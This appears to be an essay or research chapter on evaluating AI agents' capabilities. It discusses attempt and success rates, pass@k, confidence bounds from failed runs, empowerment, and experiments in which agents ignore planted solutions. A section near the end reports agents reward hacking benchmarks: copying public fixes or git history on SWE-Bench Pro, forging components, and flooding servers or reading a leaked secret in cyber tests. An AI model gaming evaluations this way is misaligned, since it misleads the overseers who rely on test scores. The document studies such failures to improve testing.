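
In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) work out in detail the idea that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it tried.

Harding and Sharadin developed this account because they were dissatisfied with a simpler one, which they think most machine-learning practitioners hold. On the simpler account, a model can do something if it does it reliably under some conditions. They object that reliable success can be a coincidence. In their example, a man called Kevin seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries, but he is really separating vases in good condition from battered ones, and in this collection the battered ones all happen to be forgeries. Similarly, a user could tell a model to answer "57" to every question and then ask for the sum of 23 and 34. The model's answer would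 be correct but would not be evidence that it can add.

Under their full definition, a model can do a task if its output reliably succeeds across a range of test questions whenever that output is best explained as directed at the task. This only has to hold under some set of background conditions, such as one way of wording the prompt.

"Trying" here means only that the output is best explained in this way, so a model does not need intentions to try. In Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test, the output should change when someone changes the task in a way that matters, and stay the same when they change only irrelevant details. A model that is trying to add 23 and 34 will give a different answer if the 23 becomes a 24, and the same answer if the user writes "plus" instead of "+". The model instructed to say "57" fails because it will still say "57" when the numbers change. Harding and Sharadin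 accept that such tests cannot always settle what a model is doing, and that researchers may sometimes have to examine its internal workings.

To evaluate a capability on this account, evaluators run the model on many questions, discard the outputs that do not count as attempts, and check how reliably the rest succeed. They repeat this under other background conditions, because a model has the capability if it is reliable under at least one set of conditions. If very few outputs count as attempts, the evidence is weak.

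Separating attempts from successes helps explain what some common techniques do. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it refuse harmful requests far more often. Harding and Sharadin think that, for most capabilities, this training changes how often the model tries but has little effect on how often it succeeds when it tries. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt may get the model to try the intended task rather than another one. Asking it to reason step by step, by contrast, makes it more likely to succeed at a task it is already trying to do.

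*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training improves models' reasoning, uses a definition that doesn't consider whether the model tries. It treats a task as beyond a model if the chance of a correct answer is negligible, which in practice means no success in a large number of attempts, such as 128. The true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, since a model with that rate would fail all 128 independent attempts about 5% of the time. This definition is easy to apply and may be sensible for mathematics problems that a model attempts every time, but it gives the same result for a model that refuses every request as for one that tries and fails.

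Harding and Sharadin also separate general abilities from specific ones. A general ability belongs to the model, and a specific ability belongs to the model in a particular setting. If a company runs a model behind a filter that blocks every harmful answer, the model keeps its general ability to write such answers but cannot exercise it there. A model can also have a specific ability without the general one. If it has memorised the answers to a set of questions, it has the specific ability to answer them in settings where no new questions come up, but no general ability to work them out. General abilities are roughly what Sharkey and colleagues call absolute capabilities, and specific abilities are close to contextual ones.

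### Trying to restore the record and trying to open the folder

Harding and Sharadin developed their account for language models that answer in text, and they leave open how to test whether a more complicated system is trying to do something. Their idea can still be applied to the lost-record task.

The agent seems to have tried to restore the record, but it failed. It searched the database, read logs and ran a repair command, and it would presumably have searched for a different customer if a different record had been missing. If it kept trying and failing in repeated runs, the conditional would be false, and the verdict would be that the agent cannot restore the record in this setting.

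The agent never tried to open the folder, however, so the failed run is no evidence that it can't. It would very likely succeed if it tried, provided it can read files elsewhere on the network. The same may be true of finding the record in the backup and copying it into the database. The agent would then be able to take every step of a route that restores the record, yet be unable to restore the record.

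Suppose, for example, that the agent opens the folder in 5 of 100 runs, restores the record in 4 of those 5, and never restores it any other way. If every run counts as an attempt to restore the record, the agent succeeds 4% of the time. If only the runs in which it opens the folder count, it succeeds 80% of the time. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how often the agent restores the record when given the task, and the second measures how often it does so once it opens the folder. They differ because the first includes the 95 runs in which the agent tried to do the job without opening the folder.

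Harding and Sharadin discuss an amendment that might seem to resolve this. They introduce it for a different problem, a model trained so well that it would never try to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. The conditional might still be true of this model, yet it seems wrong to say that the model has the ability. The amended account requires that the model have a "practically available" action that would typically achieve the goal if the model tried it. They suggest measuring practical availability by how likely the model is to perform the action.

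For the lost record, the relevant action is copying it from the backup. An agent that has received no sign of the folder is unlikely to do this, so the action is barely available to it, and on the amended account, too, the agent cannot restore the record. But the action would be just as unavailable to an agent that had seen the folder and always declined to open it. The amendment therefore has the same problem as the Apollo framework, because a low probability does not show whether the agent overlooked the folder or refused to use it.

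Whether the agent has an ability also depends on which background conditions count. Harding and Sharadin allow an evaluator to look for whichever prompt works best for a given model. A prompt that names the backup folder might lead the agent to restore the record every time, and it would then have the general ability after all. Because a generous prompt can make a test meaningless, for example by containing the answer, they exclude cases in which the model merely repeats what it was told. A prompt with the folder's name falls in between, because it gives the backup's location but leaves the agent to open the backup, find the record and write it to the database. Whether the agent "can restore the record" therefore depends on whether the evaluator allows that prompt.

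### Whether anyone can list the possibilities

The evaluators knew about the backup folder because they had put it there, but there may be other ways to restore the record that they never thought of. For instance, the customer's details might survive in an old email attachment or in the logs of a program that once printed invoices. Even simple objects can have uses that people haven't thought of, as Gibson's example of a stone with many uses suggests.

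Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that a complete list of an object's uses is impossible. An engine block, for example, can be a tractor's chassis, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts, and each use draws on only some of its properties. Its corners are essential for cracking coconuts but do not matter for a paperweight, which only has to be heavy, so someone who knows only that the block makes a good paperweight cannot deduce that it will crack a coconut. Which properties matter also depends on what the user wants, what else is to hand and what the user can do, all of which keep changing. Roli and colleagues conclude that the number of uses is indefinite, by which they mean not that it is infinite but that nobody can know the uses in advance.

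*The World Is Not a Theorem* makes a similar argument and adds that the uses of an object have no natural order, so one cannot work through them from first to last. *A third transition in science?* presents the argument as "not a mathematical proof but a conceptual demonstration", which seems right. The examples show that one use does not follow from another, but not that a use could never follow from a sufficiently full description of the object. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could deduce the coconut use if it had been told that the block has hard, sharp corners and that such corners break coconuts. They argue that nobody can say beforehand which properties a full enough description would have to include.

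They are writing about the physical world, and accept that everything in a digital environment has a formal definition. One could therefore, in principle, list every command that an agent might enter in a simulated network, but the list would be useless in practice. The basic character set for English text has 95 printable characters, which gives about 6 × 10^197 possible commands of 100 characters, and an agent may enter hundreds of commands in a run. Almost all of these would be gibberish, but nobody could check which of the remaining sequences restore a record. Evaluators who work with simulated networks therefore face much the same problem as someone trying to list the uses of a screwdriver.

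Stix and colleagues recommend that, before giving a system an affordance, people consider "every action that the affordance could enable". Nobody can consider all of them, but considering the likely and the most harmful ones is useful.

It also makes some claims about tests much easier to establish than others. The evaluators showed that a route to the record exists by taking it. To show that no other route exists, they would need stronger evidence than a list of the routes they had considered. Such evidence is sometimes available. If the database were on a computer with no network connection, for example, no route that depends on reaching it over the network would work, including those that nobody had imagined.

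### Whether machines can find new uses

Roli and colleagues also argue that only living organisms, not machines, can discover new uses for things. This is a separate and much more doubtful claim.

They argue that every algorithm works by deduction from a fixed stock of objects, properties and rules. It can combine these in vast numbers of ways, as a child can combine Lego bricks, but it cannot go beyond them, as the child could with scissors and sticky tape. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block to use. The robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, but it has no way of knowing that these properties matter and the block's position does not. If the task requires several such discoveries, no single one brings the robot measurably closer to the goal, so it could succeed only by luck. They add that an algorithm has no desires,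 so nothing in its surroundings can matter to it. They conclude that general AI cannot be achieved with present kinds of algorithms. Jaeger (2023) later made the weaker claim that achieving it this way is "extremely unlikely".

The conclusion does not follow from the impossibility of a complete list, because a machine can find a use without one by trying something and checking whether it worked. The robot example, meant to show that such a search would be hopeless, assumes that the robot searches more or less at random. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text in which people explain what things are for and how they solved problems with them, so an agent that has never seen a particular network can still guess that a company keeps backups and look for them.

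Roli and colleagues anticipate a version of this objection. They reply that a learning system's training data and the goals its designers chose still implicitly fix its stock of concepts. *Naturalizing relevance realization* likewise holds that algorithms cannot solve problems that are not "precoded (explicitly or implicitly)" for them. But if "implicitly" covers everything that a model might produce as a result of its training, no discovery by a model could count against this claim.

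AI systems made many discoveries in 2026, including the ways into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range that nobody had planted. They also solved several famous open problems in mathematics. These results are especially relevant because Roli and colleagues use mathematics as an example. They quote Andrew Wiles, who described proving Fermat's Last Theorem as stumbling through one dark room after another until he found each light switch, and they say that such insights are not algorithmic. They also say that every proof is deductive, so they could accept that a machine can produce one. But it is hard to see how they could still maintain that finding a difficult proof takes an insight no algorithm can have.

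One can defend a narrower claim. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, grants that AI is rapidly mastering formal proof but argues that it has no mechanism to invent new explanatory hypotheses, such as those behind Einstein's general theory of relativity. Proving theorems does not refute this argument. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, published that July, describe current systems as somewhat unpredictable but confined to possibilities that someone could have stated in advance. The ways into the simulated network would presumably belong to such a set of possibilities, since the network consisted entirely of software.

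Franceschelli and Musolesi's *On the Creativity of AI Agents* separates the question of whether a system's outputs are creative from that of what kind of thing the system is. Roli and colleagues mainly address the second question. An evaluator needs to know only whether an agent will find a use that the test's designers did not foresee, and the cyber range shows that agents can. Evaluators would be seriously mistaken to conclude from the argument about organisms that agents will keep to the routes on the designers' list.

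### A working definition

From here on, "an agent could do something" means that the action is *possible for this agent, in this environment, with a stated amount of help*. This definition keeps Gibson's idea that a possibility depends on both the actor and its surroundings. It also requires the evaluator to say how much of the work somebody else did.

"This agent" means a particular model in a particular scaffold. Researchers differ on what they count as part of the system. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function and treat everything around it as background conditions, while Sharkey and colleagues include the standing instructions and any attached database. On Sharkey and colleagues' approach, a hacking manual in a system's instructions can give the system new absolute capabilities, whereas the same manual on a website would be an outside resource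 that the system could reach. Either approach works if the evaluator states which one they are using.

"In this environment" covers the files, programs and network that the agent can act on, along with the resources it has been granted. A small change to the environment can make an agent fail a task every time or only some of the time. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary model that starts out solving nine of ten tasks on every attempt. After one kind of change, it solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four, so it has lost three tasks entirely. After another, it still solves nine tasks on some attempts but none of them on all four attempts, so it has become unreliable without losing any tasks. The average score can fall in both cases, so a lower average does not distinguish between them. All 13 real models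 that the study tested in one of its altered environments lost some tasks entirely.

Harding and Sharadin's account left open how much a prompt may give away. The phrase "with a stated amount of help" deals with this problem. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that work with images as well as text, shows how to make the amount of help part of the measurement. For a task that depends on earlier steps, it measures the model's probability of success under three conditions: when the model has to manage the earlier steps itself, when it receives their correct results, and when it receives wrong ones. In the lost-record task, these would be the agent's chances of restoring the record with no hint, with the true location of the backup, and with a false one. If the agent did much better with the true location than with no hint, that would mean it can use the backup but has trouble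 finding it.

Help from the evaluators also limits what an agent's success can show. If they tell the agent where the folder is and it restores the record, it has shown that it can do everything after finding the folder. If they also give it the command that writes the record to the database, its success doesn't show that it could have written that command itself.

In the original run, the agent had no help and failed to restore the record, which is some evidence that it could not do so unaided. Nobody has yet tested whether it could have restored the record if it had been told where to look.

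## How a possible action becomes a test score

An agent restores the lost record from the backup only if it finds the folder, tries to use it, and carries out the remaining steps correctly. A single score of zero does not show at which stage the agent failed. Evaluators who repeat the task many times and read the transcripts can estimate how often the agent completes each stage.

### One route

A route is one particular way of reaching a task's goal. Its *discovery rate* is the share of runs in which the agent comes across it. The *attempt rate* is the share of runs with discovery in which the agent then tries the route, and *success if attempted* is the share of attempts that reach the goal. If no other route works, then:

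success rate per run = discovery rate × attempt rate × success if attempted

Suppose the agent sees a file list that names the backup folder in 80% of runs. It tries the backup in 5% of those runs, and when it does, it restores the record 90% of the time. Its success rate is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.036, or 3.6%. In 1,000 runs, it would typically see the folder's name 800 times, try the backup 40 times and restore the record 36 times.

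The chance that this agent fails in all 50 independent runs is (1 − 0.036)^50, or about 16%. About one evaluation in six would therefore record only failures, although the agent nearly always succeeds when it tries the backup. The chance that it never tries the backup in 50 runs is 0.96^50, or about 13%, so it would have made no attempt in roughly four fifths of those all-failure evaluations.

A different agent might find the folder and try to use it every time but succeed in only 3.6% of its attempts, perhaps because it rarely writes a valid database command. The two agents would get the same scores, but help would affect them very differently.

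| | Agent that rarely tries the backup | Agent that always tries the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate | 80% | 100% |
| Attempt rate | 5% | 100% |
| Success if attempted | 90% | 3.6% |
| **Success per run with no help** | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| **Success per run if the prompt only shows the folder's name** | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| **Success per run if the prompt says to restore the record from the folder** | 90% | 3.6% |

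Showing the folder's name hardly helps the agent that rarely tries the backup, because it already sees the name in most runs. Telling it what the folder is for, and to use it, raises its success rate to 90%, assuming it follows the instruction and succeeds as often on instructed attempts as on those it chooses to make. It might succeed less often when instructed if it usually chooses to open the folder only when it already has a good plan.

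The attempt rate does not distinguish an agent that overlooked the folder's name from one that decided against opening the folder.

The multiplication also works only within a single task, or with totals pooled over tasks. Suppose that in one task the agent always discovers the route and tries it 10% of the time, while in another it discovers the route 10% of the time and then always tries it. If every attempt succeeds, the success rate is 10% on both tasks. But the discovery and attempt rates each average 55% across the two tasks, and multiplying those averages gives about 30%, three times the true success rate.

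### Repeated runs and pass@k

Evaluators call the chance of at least one success in *k* runs *pass@k*. For a single task with success rate *p* and independent runs, it is the formula from the flight-booking example:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 3.6%, pass@10 is about 31% and pass@50 about 84%. Both agents in the table have these values, so reporting pass@k instead of the average score would not tell them apart.

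Evaluators don't know *p* and have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, the obvious method is to put *c*/*n* into the formula, but on average this gives too low an answer. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, use a standard correction, which they credit to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues:

pass@*k* ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

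C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With one success in ten runs and *k* = 5, half of the choices include the successful run, so the estimate is 50%. The uncorrected formula gives 41%. Engländer and colleagues apply the same estimator to how often agents discover a route and how often they use it.

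A benchmark usually reports an average over many tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that a single-attempt score is therefore the mean of success probabilities that can differ widely between tasks. An agent with a 10% chance of solving each of ten tasks has the same expected score as one that always solves one task and never solves the other nine. If each task is run ten times and counts as solved when any run succeeds, the first agent's expected score rises to about 65%, while the second's stays at 10%.

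Developers also use different values of *k*. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares some of their published results. In one, Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. In another, Google's Gemini had between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. Failing all of 5 attempts is much weaker evidence that a model can't solve a challenge than failing all of 30.

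### What fifty failures rule out

Suppose an agent fails all 50 runs. If its true success rate per run were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^50, which falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. The evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate under these conditions is below about 6%. The "rule of three" approximates this upper limit as three divided by the number of runs.

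*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the reasoning to medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that observing no events does not justify concluding that there is no risk. Small tests put only a weak upper bound on the success rate. At 95% confidence, five failures in a row rule out only success rates above 45%, and 30 failures rule out only rates above 9.5%. An evaluator needs 299 failures and no successes to lower the bound to 1%.

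*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, shows that an agent that fails a task in every run may still be able to solve it. The original agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Two modified versions, which together ran each of those tasks eight more times, solved seven of them at least once. The study does not credit the modifications, because a task that an agent solves one time in ten has a 43% chance of remaining unsolved after eight runs. A few later successes would therefore be expected even if the agent had not changed.

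The bound applies to the product of the probabilities of discovery, attempt and success, so it may be a poor measure of skill. If the agent tried the backup in all 50 runs, its success rate when it tries is probably below 5.8%. If it tried only twice and failed both times, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 78%. If it never tried, the calculation gives no upper limit.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, judges a clean record, meaning one with no successes, by comparing how likely it would be under two hypotheses. If a capable agent succeeds with probability *q*1 per run and an incapable one with probability *q*0, then *n* failures multiply the odds that the agent is capable by:

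[(1 − *q*1) / (1 − *q*0)]^*n*

In the lost-record task, suppose that the capable agent is the one that rarely tries the backup, and that an incapable agent never succeeds. Fifty failures without help multiply the odds that the agent is capable by 0.16. A single failure after the evaluators have told the agent to restore the record from the folder multiplies those odds by 0.1. One run with the instruction is therefore better evidence than fifty without it, if the agent follows the instruction. In Kaur's example, one trial with a success probability of 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under the other provides as much evidence as about 4,400 trials with probabilities of 0.1% and 0.05%.

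A record with no successes is harder to interpret when a task has several stages. Because complete successes are rare, evaluators sometimes start the agent from a prepared position at each stage. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* what such a test implies about an agent that can keep trying. In one example, an agent fails all ten runs at each of four stages, and the evaluators want to be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. The results support that conclusion for up to 169 attempts at individual stages if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

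These figures depend on assumptions that the test does not check. One is that the agent cannot bypass any stage. Another is that, whatever has happened earlier, the agent is no more likely to pass a stage in real use than in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that a limit on the average success rate is not enough. Suppose a hidden condition holds in 10% of cases, and every attempt succeeds when it holds and fails when it does not. An agent then passes each of two stages 10% of the time, but it also passes both 10% of the time, not the 1% that multiplication suggests. Similarly, 50 repeated runs are hardly better than one if they all take place in a copy of the network where the database happens to reject every new entry.

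Even where the assumptions hold, a success rate below 6% may not be low enough for a system that many people will run many times.

### Several routes at once

Most environments contain more than one route. The lost customer's details might also be in an old email attachment, and the repair command looks like a route but doesn't work. Suppose the agent has time to pursue one idea per run. For each route, let *q* be the chance that the agent discovers and tries it, and let *s* be the chance that the route works if tried. The success rate per run is the sum of *q* × *s* over all routes. A run used for one route can't be used for another, so the values of *q* add up to at most 1.

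| Route | Share of runs in which the agent tries it | Success if attempted | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair command | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Email attachment | 26% | 30% | 7.8% |
| Backup folder | 4% | 90% | 3.6% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **11.4%** |

If the evaluators delete the repair command, which never worked, and the agent divides the freed runs between the other two routes in the same proportions as before, it will try the email attachment in about 87% of runs and the backup in about 13%. Its score will rise to 38%, even though the evaluators changed nothing else.

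Giving an agent another way to succeed can lower its score. An agent that uses the backup in every run would restore the record 90% of the time. If it tries a conspicuous email archive instead in half of its runs, its score falls to 60%. Evaluators therefore can't assume that an attempt rate measured in one environment will stay the same in a network with different distractions.

Competition matters less if an agent tries another route when one fails, but to do this the agent must recognise the failure. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, 93% of the failed runs on one computer ended with the agent submitting a repair that the tests rejected, and only 0.4% ended because time ran out. More time would not have helped most of those runs unless the agent had also learned that its repair was wrong.

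Giving agents one way to solve a task may make them less likely to use another. When Engländer and colleagues gave coding agents a file-editing tool in addition to the command line, the agents solved more tasks but became less likely to use a ready-made solution that they had come across. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents go straight to the editing tool instead of examining their environment first.

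### Measuring what is possible

Discovery and attempt rates describe what an agent does. Some researchers have instead tried to measure what an environment makes possible, whatever the actor chooses. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure based on information theory, the mathematics of how much a signal can convey. An actor's empowerment is the capacity of the channel from its actions to what it later senses:

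*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

*A* is the actions and *S* is what the actor senses afterwards. *I*(*A*; *S*) is the average information, in bits, that *S* gives about *A*, and the maximum is over every way of choosing the actions. If actions always have predictable results, the maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the actor can reach.

Salge, Glackin and Polani's later introduction to the idea, *Empowerment* (2013), illustrates it with a maze. At each step, the actor can stay where it is or move one square north, south, east or west, and a move into a wall has no effect. In the open it can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach only three, which gives about 1.6 bits. Two steps in the open allow 25 sequences of actions but lead to only 13 different squares, so empowerment is about 3.7 bits.

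The same calculation works for a file server. An agent that can open any one of eight folders, each with different contents, has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment over that choice. If an administrator locks four of them and those four all return the same error message, only five results are distinguishable, and empowerment falls to about 2.3 bits. The figure is the same even if the agent never opens a folder. The formula uses the best way of choosing actions only to score the situation, not to predict what the actor will do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes this point about a similar measure.

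Empowerment therefore resembles Gibson's affordances in that it does not depend on what the actor chooses. Salge and colleagues also distinguish actual empowerment from the actor's own estimate of it, which may be wrong if the actor's model of the world is wrong, much as real affordances differ from perceived ones. But empowerment counts only effects that the actor can later sense. A command that silently deletes a file on another machine would add nothing to an agent's empowerment if the agent could never observe the result.

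Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, bring affordances into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. They start from an "intent", the result that an action is meant to have. The intent of "move left" in a grid, for example, is to end up one square to the left. Let *I*ₐ(*s*) be the intended distribution of results for action *a* in situation *s*, and *P*(· | *s*, *a*) the actual one. The pair of *s* and *a* counts as an affordance if:

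*d*(*I*ₐ(*s*), *P*(· | *s*, *a*)) ≤ ε

The distance *d* is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. The tolerance is ε. Moving left is an affordance in most of the grid but not beside the left-hand wall. If a move works 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the actor in place, the distance is 0.1, so the move counts as an affordance with a tolerance of 0.2 but not 0.05. In effect, this definition turns success if attempted into a yes or a no.

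Whether an object affords an action does not depend on the reward for taking it. Khetarpal and colleagues say that a coffee machine affords making coffee even when the actor is about to go to bed, much as Gibson's postbox affords letter-mailing even to people with no letters.

The definition is meant to make planning easier. A system that considers only the pairs on its list has fewer actions to compare and less to learn about the world, which can lead to better plans when data are scarce. But it also treats every other pair as impossible. If nobody specified an intent that covers a useful result, the system may leave out actions that would achieve it.

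Neither measure includes a discovery rate or an attempt rate, so neither can predict a test score. Empowerment also doesn't depend on the goal, so in the file-server example a folder of lunch menus adds as much to it as the backup does. Khetarpal and colleagues' definition can single out the backup, but only if someone has specified the intended result and knows how likely each action is to produce it. Applying it to every route in a network would require the list of possibilities that evaluators don't have.

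### Routes that the builders did not intend

Routes missing from the evaluators' list can also make a score too high. A well-documented case is SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks based on changes people had already made to publicly available software. The agent receives the code from before the change, and hidden tests check its work. But the correct solutions were on the public web, so an agent could pass by finding and copying them. In some copies of the tasks, the solutions were also in the code's stored history, which included later versions.

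In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports the size of this effect in tests at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. A second AI system read the transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 on all 731 tasks and judged that the model had looked up the finished change on the web in 57% of runs and taken it from the stored history in 9%. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

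The drop is smaller than the amount of copying would suggest. By Jain's count, 63% of Opus 4.8's successes relied on a retrieved answer. These made up about 55 points of its original score, yet it lost only 14 points, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks by other means. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a leading model that had copied solutions word for word on 351 tasks. With access to GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. In both cases, the model could do most of the tasks without copying, but probably could not have done the rest.

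Blocking known routes does not guarantee that the rest are harmless. Dan and colleagues found that some agents, unable to download a software component they needed, forged one outside the files they were supposed to submit. The forgeries passed in the agents' own workspaces but failed when the evaluators applied the submitted changes to a clean copy. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, describes its own separate set of fixes in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* and acknowledges that stronger models may find further ways round them.

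Dan and colleagues also corrected errors that lowered agents' scores. One hidden test required a program to report an application's name as "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app", and every agent failed. After they clarified the instructions, all five systems shown in that example passed.

Cyber evaluations have similar problems. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe a search through test logs from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One test required agents to exploit a particular software flaw, but in at least 4.8% of the logs, the agent succeeded by overwhelming the server with traffic or data instead. Rates on two other benchmarks were well below 1%. In another case, agents were meant to obtain a secret string by hacking, but CAISI had accidentally left it in a configuration file, where agents found it.

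Whether such a success should count depends on what the evaluators want to know. A real attacker who only wants to disable a server can overwhelm it with data, so that result is relevant to the risk of disruption, but it provides little evidence of skill at exploiting the flaw. No real target has a configuration file containing the answer to a test. An agent that reads the string there has shown that it can search its surroundings, but it may still be unable to break into the software.

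## Experiments on whether agents use what they find

To measure discovery and attempt rates separately, evaluators need a route that they know works and can recognise in a transcript. Engländer and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Cohere, created one by putting the complete solution to each task where the agent would probably find it. In their experiments, published in April 2026, agents usually saw the solution but often did not use it.

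### Planting the solution

Engländer and colleagues used three sets of tasks. Terminal-Bench has 80 varied command-line tasks, such as processing data or administering a system. In SWE-Bench Verified, agents fix reported problems in real software. In AppWorld, they do everyday chores in simulated apps, such as messaging all the friends who don't have an account with a payment service. For the first two, the researchers saved the solution as a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. For AppWorld, they added a command called "solution", whose help text read "returns the complete solution to this task".

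The researchers tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that they had trained further on agent tasks. Each agent had ten runs per task. A run counted as a discovery if the planted file or command appeared in the output of a command the agent ran. It counted as an interaction if the agent then issued a command that referred to what was planted, for example to open the file. The attempt rate is the number of interactions divided by the number of discoveries.

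| Tasks | Model | Discovery | Interaction | Attempt rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63% |
| | Command A Reasoning | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 18% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 11% |
| | Command A Reasoning | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.54% | 0.53% | 0.5% |
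| | GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| | Command A Reasoning | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |

The Command A Reasoning figures are for a version trained on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

The gap between finding the solution and using it was widest on AppWorld. In one transcript, gpt-oss-120b listed "solution" among the available apps but went on to read the help text for the phone app. Adding a one-command solution to every task raised its AppWorld score only from 40.5% to 43.1%. On Terminal-Bench, where it used the solution far more often, its score rose from 44.5% to 55.9%.

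Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore most of the solutions they discover. Every model did so on SWE-Bench and AppWorld, but on Terminal-Bench two of the three models followed up on about 63% of their discoveries.

An agent that opens the file may not follow it, so interaction is only a rough measure of use. When the instructions told gpt-oss-120b to find the file and run it, the model interacted with the file in 95% of runs and passed in about 82%. When the researchers instead put the text of the solution in the instructions, the model passed in 76%. So this agent could usually use a solution when the instructions pointed to it or included it.

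Engländer and colleagues say that the agents lack "environmental curiosity", which they define as the capability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) would reserve the word "curiosity" for systems that predict how their surroundings will respond, improve those predictions as they act, and choose actions for what they will learn. An interaction rate does not measure any of these abilities, and "attempt rate" is a more modest name for the result because it does not assume a cause.

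### What changed the attempt rate

Engländer and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On Terminal-Bench, its interaction rate rose with effort, from 11% to 28% to 37%. Part of this increase came from discovery, which rose from 63% to 81%, but the attempt rate also rose, from 18% to 46%. On SWE-Bench, interaction rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, while on AppWorld it stayed close to zero at every level.

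On SWE-Bench, removing the file-editing tool and leaving only the command line also raised gpt-oss-120b's interaction rate, from 8.4% to 16.0% in one scaffold and from 11.3% to 17.4% in another. Agents that used the solution started doing so at about the same point in both conditions, at a median of step 18 with the editor and step 15 without it. The editor therefore seems to stop some agents from looking at the solution at all, rather than making them look later.

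How often gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in Terminal-Bench also depended on the prompt. It did so in 23% of runs with a basic prompt, 29% with an instruction to explore the environment first, and 37% with an instruction to investigate every file it discovered. The 37% in the table comes from this last prompt, which the researchers also used in their other Terminal-Bench experiments. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports that telling Qwen models to check a project's stored history before editing raised the scores of three of them by between 8% and 21%, partly because the history contained later fixes.

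Engländer and colleagues say that the configurations with the most curiosity also perform best on the original tasks, which holds for the prompts but not for the tools. The instruction to investigate every file also gave the best score on unmodified Terminal-Bench, 44.5% against 40.0% with the basic prompt. However, in the scaffold where removing the editor nearly doubled interaction, it cut gpt-oss-120b's score on the original SWE-Bench tasks from 50.8% to 5.8%.

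The breadth of the training data had a smaller effect. The researchers compared a version of Command A Reasoning trained only on AppWorld tasks with the version trained on the broader range of command-line tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained version solved more tasks in a single run (44.2% versus 34.5%) but used the planted solution less often (3.7% versus 6.3%). With ten runs per task, the broadly trained version solved slightly more tasks, which suggests it tried a wider variety of approaches.

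Training on the same kind of task as the test does not always reduce interaction. On SWE-Bench, a version trained on software tasks used the planted solution more often than the version trained on command-line tasks (21.5% against 14.8%), though each figure comes from a single training run. All the versions learned from example runs by gpt-oss-120b. The researchers kept only the shortest successful run for each task, which may have taught the models not to investigate anything off the direct path. Three attempts to train models specifically to use unexpected information did not raise interaction rates.

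### Ten runs instead of one

The broadly trained Command A Reasoning used the AppWorld solution in 6.3% of single runs. Over ten runs, it used the solution at least once on 41.5% of tasks. If every run on every task had an independent 6.3% chance of using the solution, the expected figure would be about 48% (1 − (1 − 0.063)^10).

We would expect a shortfall like this if the agent used the solution repeatedly on some tasks and rarely or never on others. But the AppWorld shortfall is small, and the figures are averages over three separately trained copies of the model. One copy reached 47.4%, about what we would expect if the runs were independent and each had the same chance of using the solution.

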